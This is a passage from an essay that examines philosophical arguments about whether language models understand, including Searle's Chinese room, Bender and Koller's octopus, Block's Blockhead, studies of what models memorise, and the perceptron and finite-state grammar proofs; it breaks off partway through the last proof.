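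People make similar mistakes, though. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. Cappelen and Dever point out that children plainly have minds, even though they give irrelevant answers, invent things and sometimes burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to. To show that a system lacks an ability, a sceptic therefore needs failures that a system with the ability would be unlikely to make, and that have no better explanation, such as the way the system receives its input.

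Grzankowski and colleagues add that it is often unclear how far a system can differ from human performance before we should say that it lacks the ability, particularly if it does better than people on other tasks. A record of failures also covers only the models that researchers tested. To extend the conclusion to later models, a sceptic has to explain what about predicting tokens caused the failures and why further training would not remove them.

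## The Chinese room

The Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, is the best-known attempt to name something that understanding needs and computers lack. It predates ChatGPT by four decades, but sceptics about language models still use it or arguments based on it.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the stories and that it explained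 how people understand them. Searle called this position strong AI. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing:

1. The first batch comes without instructions, and to him it is just squiggles.
2. The second batch comes with rules, written in English, for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow them because they identify each symbol purely by its shape.
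3. The third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response.

The people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "a program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". He doesn't know they use these names. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

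The people outside also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages are equally good, but he knows what the English stories are about and has no idea that the Chinese ones mention hamburgers. Searle concluded that he could do everything Schank's computer does and still understand no Chinese. Since the computer has nothing that he lacks, he argued, it doesn't understand its stories either.

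### The argument in premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the narrow form of the argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

This is valid, because strong AI makes a claim about every system that runs the program.

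Searle also drew a wider conclusion from the room, which depends on a distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax here means the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by their form. Semantics means what they are about:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, since a thought about hamburgers is about something.
3. Syntax is not by itself sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

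A person who says "it only follows rules, so it doesn't understand" has given only the first step of Searle's argument. Searle adds a general reason to think that following rules isn't enough for understanding, which is that a man could follow all the rules and still understand no Chinese. That reason may be bad, but an argument that includes it doesn't commit the redescription fallacy.

Searle claims only that nothing understands *solely* because it runs a program. To show that a particular computer understands nothing, a sceptic needs the stronger premise that no system running a program can understand. Searle rejects that premise because, he says, people also run any number of programs, under some description, and people can think. In his view, brains understand because of the causal powers of their biology. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might understand too, and compares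 that question to whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

To conclude from "programs are not enough for understanding" that a particular computer does not understand, one must also assume that its hardware doesn't supply what the program lacks. Searle assumes this about ordinary computers, but his thought experiment gives no evidence for it, because a man runs the program in the room, not computer hardware. This gap does little to help defenders of strong AI, however, since they held that the program was enough and the hardware didn't matter.

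### The systems reply

The man is only part of what produces the answers. The room also contains the rules, the symbols and his scratch paper. According to the systems reply, he doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. He corresponds to a computer's central processor, and a believer in strong AI doesn't have to think that the processor alone understands anything.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The man would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

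The last step is doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball. Few cricketers could solve one on paper, so something inside a person can have an ability the person lacks. Ned Block and David Cole think the man who has memorised the program would be like a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head.

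Cole illustrates this with possible conversations. Schank's program could only answer a few questions about restaurants, but a program that passed for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast. The program might also answer questions in Korean, reporting different memories and denying that it knew any Chinese. We would then have some reason to count two speakers, neither of them Searle. John Haugeland similarly argues that Searle only implements the other mind, so his own failure to understand Chinese is irrelevant.

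Searle anticipated a version of this reply. He said that the supposed Chinese-speaking part of him would know only that one squiggle follows another, while the English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He argued that the only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that its answers are good, and that whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. He added that his stomach also processes information, at some level of description, so by the same standard it would understand things too.

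The comparison with the stomach is not very convincing, because no natural way of reading a stomach's contents turns them into sensible answers about restaurants. Searle is right that good answers don't prove the system understands, but his critics need to claim only that the man's ignorance doesn't prove the system lacks understanding. The claim that the Chinese part merely knows which squiggle follows which just restates the conclusion, so the thought experiment doesn't prove the third premise.

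Some people still find the systems reply incredible. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Dneprov's protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. It seems odd to say that the stadium understood Portuguese, but we can't rule it out just because none of the students did, since no neuron understands Portuguese either.

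### Do the rules have to be simple?

Working through the rules of a modern language model by hand would take Searle far longer than using the slim rule book a reader might picture. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per token. If he did one every second without sleeping, he would need about 6,300 years for each token and about 127,000 years for a sentence of 20 tokens.

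Searle's argument doesn't officially depend on the rules being simple, since he says the man can have any formal program you like. He also considers a program as complex as a brain, which simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. In this version, the man operates water pipes instead of handling symbols, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, nor do the two together, because the pipes copy the brain's formal structure but not the causal powers that produce understanding.

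A sceptic who thinks next-token prediction is too simple to yield understanding can't use Searle's argument to support that view. Its premise about mechanism is that programs are formal, which applies to every program, however complicated and whether or not it predicts tokens. If Searle is right, running a perfect simulation of a brain is no more sufficient for understanding than running a chatbot.

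Complexity affects how much we should trust our intuitions about the room. It seems obvious that a man with a ledger doesn't amount to a Chinese speaker, but less obvious what to say about pipes that reproduce the organisation of a whole brain. The feeling that they are only pipes is much like what Leibniz's visitor feels inside the mill. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. Such neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they produce someone who understands English.

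Anyone who is sure that the pipes in Cole's example don't understand should be able to say what neurons add, though the example doesn't show that they do. Searle answers that neurons add "causal powers", but he doesn't specify which ones. Seth's proposals about metabolism are one way to specify them, though they are about consciousness rather than understanding.

### The octopus

Another reply to Searle was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to things. Searle observed that this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He also denied that it would help, because the camera's signals would be just more symbols the man in the room didn't understand. Many philosophers and linguists disagree on this point and think the missing connection to the world is the real problem.

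The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied that idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Small talk goes well. Then the islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus couldn't give useful advice, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. GPT-2, an early language model, did badly on prompts of this kind.

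Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus encounters only the expressions, which they call form. Their key premise is that nobody can learn the relation from form alone, which is a claim about training data. Unlike the man in the room, the octopus follows no rule book and can be as clever as we like, so the argument doesn't depend on its mechanism being simple. Any other method of learning from the same messages would fail too. The argument wouldn't apply to a next-token predictor that had also learned from photographs of bears.

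### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models mean nothing because the models lack the necessary intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, so they naturally take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, what her words mean depends partly on what she had in mind, even when her listeners have a better interpretation.

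They then extend the point to all words. The same sounds and marks could belong to countless possible languages, so on their view a word has a definite meaning on a given occasion only if its user has suitable beliefs and intentions. These can be implicit. Sita need not think about linguistic conventions, as long as her concept of the flying mammal explains why she said "bat".

If an ant crawling in the sand happened to trace out Sita's sentence, the ant wouldn't have said anything, although a passer-by would read the trail as English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the trail's meaning *ersatz*, and think chatbot answers have only this kind of meaning. They accept that we can still learn from chatbots, because pretending a competent speaker wrote the answers often leads us to true beliefs.

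Both of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premises are about intention, but they rely on facts about mechanism and training to argue that language models lack the right kind of intention. For example, they say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. This is true only at the input. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adjusts the vector for a word based on other words in the text. A few layers in, "bat" after a mention of caves has a different vector from "bat" after a mention of cricket.

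They could reply that the adjusted vectors can still be interpreted in many ways, but so can patterns of neural firing. On their own account, an implicit belief needs internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with their properties. Researchers would have to look inside a network to find out whether it has such units.

They also argue that because developers train language models on token prediction from start to finish, any implicit beliefs the models have must be about correlations between tokens. This comes close to the 2026 form of the redescription fallacy, because it infers what a system's internal states are about from its learning objective. The same reasoning would imply that all human beliefs are about leaving descendants, since natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors do so.

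### Words that already refer

Semantic externalists deny that meaning, or at least reference, depends on what is in the speaker's head. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still a claim about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from people who already used it for him.

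Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could refer in the same way, because its training text consists of words with a history of meaningful use, not bare forms. This is a direct reply to the octopus argument, since the signals in the cable were already about coconuts and bears.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a speaker can't borrow a name without intending to. They quote Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any intention borrowing requires must be very slight, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

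In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever do not require the intention. They suggest that a name in a system's output refers to the dominant source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that, on this view, a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be talking about the boxer Muhammad Ali.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) also try to explain how a machine without intentions could produce meaningful text. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the wind blew the page into the copier. But language models write new sentences, so the explanation has to cover more than copying.

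Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that picks single words at random from human writing. Each word keeps its reference, but the strings are mostly gibberish, and any sentence that appears is a fluke, like one blown into sand by the wind. A second program swaps one name for another, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program copies meaningful words and reliably preserves their structure. They propose that language models do something similar by preserving "intelligibility", the possibility that someone could understand a sentence by the conventions of its language.

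Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. A model trained on it, with all the statistics held fixed, would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model isn't responding to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce identical pages in both cases, and they agree that photocopies are meaningful.

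Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for their own account. Language models can apparently invent new names for new things, and an invented name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. This would be easy to explain if the models had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has such states if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well, even if the system isn't conscious.

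Even if a model's words inherit their reference from human writing, that does little to show that the model understands. A library is full of sentences that refer to things, but it doesn't understand them. A sceptic could therefore accept Lederman and Mahowald's account of copying, give up the claim that chatbot outputs are meaningless, and still deny that chatbots understand.

### Meaning from inference

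Piantadosi and Hill reply that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. This reply has more bearing on understanding, because drawing inferences is something a system does. Logical words are the clearest example. On this view, to mean "and" by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". This doesn't require having seen anything that "and" refers to.

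Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer by applying Searle's third premise to a single word. They say that an AND gate, a common electronic component, has the same pattern. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the 1s might stand for "true", "bright" or "high voltage". They conclude that the pattern amounts to the logical "and" only if A and B already have content, and they argued earlier that a model's outputs have none.

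An inferentialist can reply that no concept gets its meaning from a single rule. The concept of a bear is connected with animals, danger, fur, forests and thousands of other things, and an AND gate has no such connections. A sceptic will say that these connections are only more syntax.

### Søgaard's map

Søgaard distinguishes five positions, which makes it easier to see who disagrees about what. He uses "inferential meaning" for meaning that depends only on relations between expressions.

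| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through a chain of use that includes the training text | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Mollo and Millière |

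Søgaard suspects that defenders of positions 1 and 2 disagree mainly about words. Language models do well on tests of synonyms and entailment, such as whether buying a car means buying a vehicle. They are too small to store most of their training text, so they can't be relying on memory alone. Defenders of position 1 can accept this and call the ability sophisticated syntax. Søgaard also notes that anyone who argues from a purely syntactic training objective to a purely syntactic model assumes, without saying so, that syntax can't give rise to semantics. He regards that assumption as an empirical claim.

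Positions 4 and 5 depend on theories of reference, and Søgaard objects to both. If a causal link to human text is enough, as position 4 holds, then a network that has learned only to put capital letters after full stops would count as understanding language. Against position 5, he imagines a base model so good at dialogue that training on feedback changes nothing. Position 5 implies that the resulting chatbot would understand and the base model would not, even though the two are identical.

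He finds that absurd, and it is if understanding is an ability, because the two systems can do exactly the same things. It is less absurd as a claim about reference. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery differ only in their history, but only the genuine one is money. Søgaard prefers a sixth position, on which some concepts, such as colours, get their reference from internal structure, and others, such as proper names, get it from chains of use.

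The disagreement between positions 2 and 3 depends more on evidence. Researchers have found that networks trained on separate bodies of text in two languages learn vectors arranged so similarly that a program can align them and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated text. Søgaard concludes that such networks learn more than syntax or relations between expressions. He calls this weak reference, because it connects one representation with another and not directly with things. Bender and Koller could accept the result and reply that matching English forms to German forms doesn't connect either to things in the world, such as bears. That reply is harder to make about similar results with images, because bears cause photographs of bears.

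## Blockhead, a machine that answers from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up replies that people wrote beforehand. Philosophers now call it Blockhead. Block argued that the machine is not intelligent, and far more people accept his argument than Searle's from a year earlier, which applied to every computer program.

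Block wanted a counterexample to the view that intelligence is just the ability to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. By "intelligent" he meant capable of thought or reason, not clever. The view was inspired by Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which.

### Aunt Bertha on tape

Suppose two parties converse for an hour, taking turns to type a sentence. English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into the hour. A large, well-funded team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they might use the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

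The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every conversation on its tape that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write a single reply to each thing the judge might say and arrange the judge's possible remarks and the replies as a branching tree.

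If the programmers have done their job, the machine replies sensibly to anything. Block nevertheless thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a good pun, for example, one of the programmers came up with it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Block denied that psychologism was a prejudice in favour of human brains. If Martians talked and traded with us for years, and psychologists then found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours, it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they had never been intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing sensible replies, but it doesn't require everyone to produce them in the same way.

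Block also argued that he wasn't changing the meaning of "intelligence". In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. He looks like a genius until we learn his method. So we already accept that impressive performance can mislead us about intelligence.

### Why this description rules out intelligence

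The argument "it looks up its replies in a table, so it isn't intelligent" has the same form as "it predicts the next token, so it doesn't understand". Both leave out a premise. In the first argument, the missing premise is that nothing that answers only by looking up stored replies is intelligent, but most people who hear Block's description accept it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that almost everyone agrees with Block's conclusion, although McDermott himself does not.

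The premise is plausible because Block's description covers everything that happens between a question and its answer. The machine compares the conversation so far with its entries and types the reply stored with the match, and this procedure has no further organisation to describe. By contrast, "neurons firing" and "predicts the next token" leave open how a system arrives at its answer.

The entries are also independent of one another. Suppose a programmer alters the tape so that Aunt Bertha answers "13" when asked for 7 + 5. If the judge then asks whether 7 + 5 is even, she will still say yes, because that reply is stored in a separate entry. A person who came to believe that 7 + 5 was 13 would also change their answers to many other questions.

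Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because of how it processes information, not because its replies are second-hand. He argues in a note that if the tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers at all, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". On his account, borrowing from other people doesn't by itself rule out intelligence. This bears on language models, since sceptics often say that any sense in their output comes from the people who wrote the training text.

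Block admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing would consist of. He compares his position to that of someone given a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive. We can reject that definition without having a better one.

A few philosophers dispute Block's conclusion that the machine isn't intelligent, or his explanation of why. Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that it isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says it is not obvious that we should deny Blockhead intelligence, since it processes information, however inefficiently, and behaves well as a result.

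McDermott objects by supposing that cognitive scientists have written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, and that we accept the program as intelligent. In an hour, the program could pass through only finitely many states. An automatic procedure could therefore work out in advance what it would do after every possible input and store the results as a tree. McDermott regards that tree as an optimised version of the program, equally intelligent but able to run for only an hour.

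A calculator can print a multiplication table, but someone who reads 56 off the sheet hasn't multiplied 7 by 8. In the same way, any thinking behind McDermott's tree may have happened only while the procedure was building it. The original program might also use one stored belief about Aunt Bertha's husband in thousands of different replies, whereas the tree stores each reply separately. McDermott shows that a table could have a more interesting origin than Block's team of programmers, but he must also assume that turning the program into a tree preserves everything that made it intelligent.

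### The size of the table

Block estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott allowed for longer messages and estimated the size of the tree for 50 exchanges at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. He calculated how much information a region of space can hold and how fast signals can cross it. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he put the limit at no more than a few seconds.

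Block had replied to this kind of objection in advance. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. This defends his conclusion well, but people who ask about language models are asking about machines that exist. If a complete table can't fit into the universe, a machine that converses well for an hour isn't using one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it might still be using some other unintelligent method.

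A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings of 100 tokens, which is roughly a paragraph. Most of these are gibberish. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ strings remain. A table like Block's tree needs fewer entries because it stores only one reply to each input. If the person supplies 50 of the 100 tokens, the table must still cover about 10⁵⁰ different inputs.

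In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model can store. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each sequence contains 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. The researchers calculated how much a model had memorised by taking the total information in the sequences and subtracting the number of bits still needed to encode them with the model's help.

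As the training set grew, the total rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Models of different sizes stored around 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate a model with a trillion parameters could memorise 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or about 450 gigabytes. Even if each of the 10⁵⁰ inputs took only one bit, storing them would require nearly 3 × 10³⁷ such models.

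The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a trillion is a large extrapolation. Other measurements differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the range from earlier work, while an experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8. None of this affects the comparison, because a trillion parameters stored in 16 bits each, as they often are, take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a model can't memorise more than that.

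### What language models memorise

No language model is a complete Blockhead, then, but one could still produce many of its answers from memory. Millière and Buckner take this possibility seriously. They report that deep networks can learn randomly assigned labels for millions of examples, where there is no principle to discover. They also mention lawsuits, including one by the New York Times, that document models reproducing substantial portions of copyrighted text word for word.

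A model that reproduces a string has not necessarily memorised it. If it correctly gives 2¹⁰⁰ as 1267650600228229401496703205376, it may have seen that number in training or worked it out. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish what a model has stored about particular passages from what it could predict using general knowledge of the language.

They tested the distinction on real web text, again in sequences of 64 tokens, after carefully removing duplicates. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it produced the rest exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence. As the training sets grew, the share they completed fell until it almost exactly matched the share for 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. By then the models were completing training sequences because the text was predictable rather than because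 they had seen it in training.

The models also got better at predicting unseen text only once there was too much training text to memorise, at around 100,000 sequences. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model that has run out of room for separate examples has to store what they have in common.

Full-sized models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one bit per 520 tokens of training text. It can't have kept most of that text word for word, though it could have kept some. Their experiment may understate how much ordinary models copy, because they removed duplicates, while text such as famous speeches and software licences appears many times on the web.

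In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner cite research showing that language models memorise some training sequences verbatim and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Novel text rules out simple copying, but it's easy to produce. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It could respond to sentences nobody had typed before by spotting keywords and swapping "me" for "you". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, but Block considered it totally without intelligence.

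### Filling in between stored examples

Sceptics can accept all this and still say that language models interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases by blending stored examples that resemble them. This position is stronger than the claim that models are Blockheads, because it allows for novel output and doesn't require an impossible amount of storage.

Falling objects give a simple example of interpolation. Suppose a program has only two data points: an object falls 19.6 metres in two seconds and 44.1 metres in three. For two and a half seconds, it takes the midpoint, 31.9 metres, which is close to the true figure of 30.7 (ignoring air resistance). For six seconds, it extends the same straight line and gives 117.7 metres, but the true figure is 176.6. Its answers are accurate only near its examples, so someone who tested it only on times between two and three seconds might think it knew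 the law of falling bodies.

Millière and Buckner report that the success of language models is often brittle in a similar way. The altered riddles about the surgeon are an example.

But "interpolates" describes a mechanism much less completely than "looks up its replies in a table". Everyone knows what it means for one time in an object's fall to lie between two others, whereas what lies between two sentences depends on what counts as similar. A model that judges similarity by shared words will blend its examples very differently from one that judges it by grammatical structure or by the logical form of an argument. A sceptic who says only that models interpolate leaves out which features they use, and this matters because it is less clear what a model lacks if it blends examples according to the features that really determine the answer. Millière and Buckner point out that philosophers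 in the empiricist tradition, including David Hume, have thought that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence.

Researchers can control a model's training text to test whether it does more than blend similar-looking sentences. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between them. Blending wouldn't explain this, because none of the training sentences had that form. The result suggests that the models had learned something about subjects, though only about this one part of grammar.

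Researchers can also change irrelevant details, such as names or wording, to see whether the answers stay the same, or change a relevant detail to see whether the answers change as they should. If several explanations still fit the behaviour, researchers have to look inside the network. In one study, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity impaired its verb agreement, which is evidence that the model was using that information.

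None of these tests would satisfy a sceptic who thinks understanding requires consciousness or contact with the world. But they can distinguish a system that blends examples by surface resemblance from one that grasps how a task works, and the dispute about interpolation is about that difference.

### Morgan's canon

Millière and Buckner propose the null hypothesis that a language model is only a Blockhead. This follows Morgan's canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's rule in animal psychology that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it did. Morgan had watched his fox terrier learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog discovered the trick by accident and improved with practice, so its skill could be explained without an understanding of latches, though it might have looked like one.

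The usual deflationary explanations of animal behavior are reflexes, innate responses and simple conditioning. Millière and Buckner add memory lookup for machines. Lookup is a useful explanation to start with because it leads researchers to check whether a test question appeared in the training data before they credit a model with answering it.

Whether the deflationary explanation is simpler depends on whether one counts the table as well as the procedure. This matters because some people argue that the explanation's simplicity makes it more likely to be true. Blockhead's procedure is very simple, but it needs an enormous table. A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, and for numbers of up to ten digits it has 10²⁰. Column addition with carrying fits on a page and works for numbers of any length. If a system correctly adds any two numbers of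 up to ten digits, the hypothesis that it has learned a method is simpler overall than the hypothesis that it has stored the answers.

McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that the Turing test also require a program to be of reasonable size, and so to compress its information about the world. Block considered a similar amendment and replied that it conceded his point, because it judges a system partly by its internal processing.

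Memorisation is therefore the simpler explanation when a model succeeds on a few well-known questions, and some general method is simpler when it succeeds on a huge variety of new ones. That method may still fall short of the one people use. Weizenbaum's program also had general rules, and a network might rely on a large collection of shortcuts.

The null hypothesis also has to be specific enough for evidence to count against it. "The model stored this answer" predicts that the model will do worse on equivalent questions that were not in its training data. "It's just pattern matching" predicts nothing until someone says which patterns. Researchers have to test the hypothesis separately for each ability, because the same model might recite Hamlet's soliloquy from memory and work out a sum it has never seen.

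## Perceptrons and finite-state grammars

Block's case against his machine relies on the judgement, shared by nearly everyone, that looking up replies isn't thinking. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers produced two arguments from mechanism that don't rely on such a judgement. Each starts from a simple description of a kind of machine and proves that no machine fitting that description can perform a certain task.

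### A single threshold unit

The perceptron was an early neural network, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Its basic component is the threshold unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. With inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold θ, it outputs 1 exactly when

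w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what such machines cannot compute. The best-known example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A threshold unit that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | θ > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
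| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | θ > w₁ + w₂ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights and threshold works, so no amount of training could find one.

Three threshold units can compute exclusive-or, though a single unit cannot. One unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and another outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. Their outputs, h₁ and h₂, go to a third unit, which outputs 1 when h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1. If exactly one input is 1, then h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the network outputs 1. If both inputs are 1, or both are 0, then h₁ and h₂ are equal and the network outputs 0. The description "only threshold units" is true of this network, but it doesn't rule out computing exclusive-or.

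Most of Minsky and Papert's theorems concern a machine richer than a single threshold unit, in which many detectors each look at part of an image and a threshold unit combines their outputs. They proved, for example, that such a machine can't tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even unless at least one detector covers the whole image. Exclusive-or is this problem for an image with only two positions, each of which may hold a black dot.

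In 1969 nobody had a good way to train a network with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be a dead end, but they presented this as an intuition for other researchers to confirm or reject. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Research on them declined in the 1970s, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that trains all the layers together, and their networks learned exclusive-or, among other problems. This did not contradict the earlier proof, which was only about single units.

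### Counting a's and b's

In 1956 the American linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, asked whether a very simple kind of machine, the finite-state grammar, could generate all the sentences of English and nothing else. A finite-state grammar has a finite number of states. It starts in an initial state, produces a symbol each time it moves to another state, and completes a sentence when it returns to the initial state. The available moves depend only on the current state, so that state is the grammar's only memory.

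The strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on each consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose a grammar with k states generates exactly these strings.

1. Take the k + 1 strings that have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k + 1 a's. For each one, choose a route by which the grammar produces it, and note the state it reaches after the last a.
2. There are k + 1 strings but only k states, so two of the strings must share a state at that point. Say that one has m a's and the other has n.
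3. The grammar can then follow the route for the string with m a's as far as the shared state, and finish along the route for the string with n.
4. It therefore also produces m a's followed by n b's, which it was not supposed to do.

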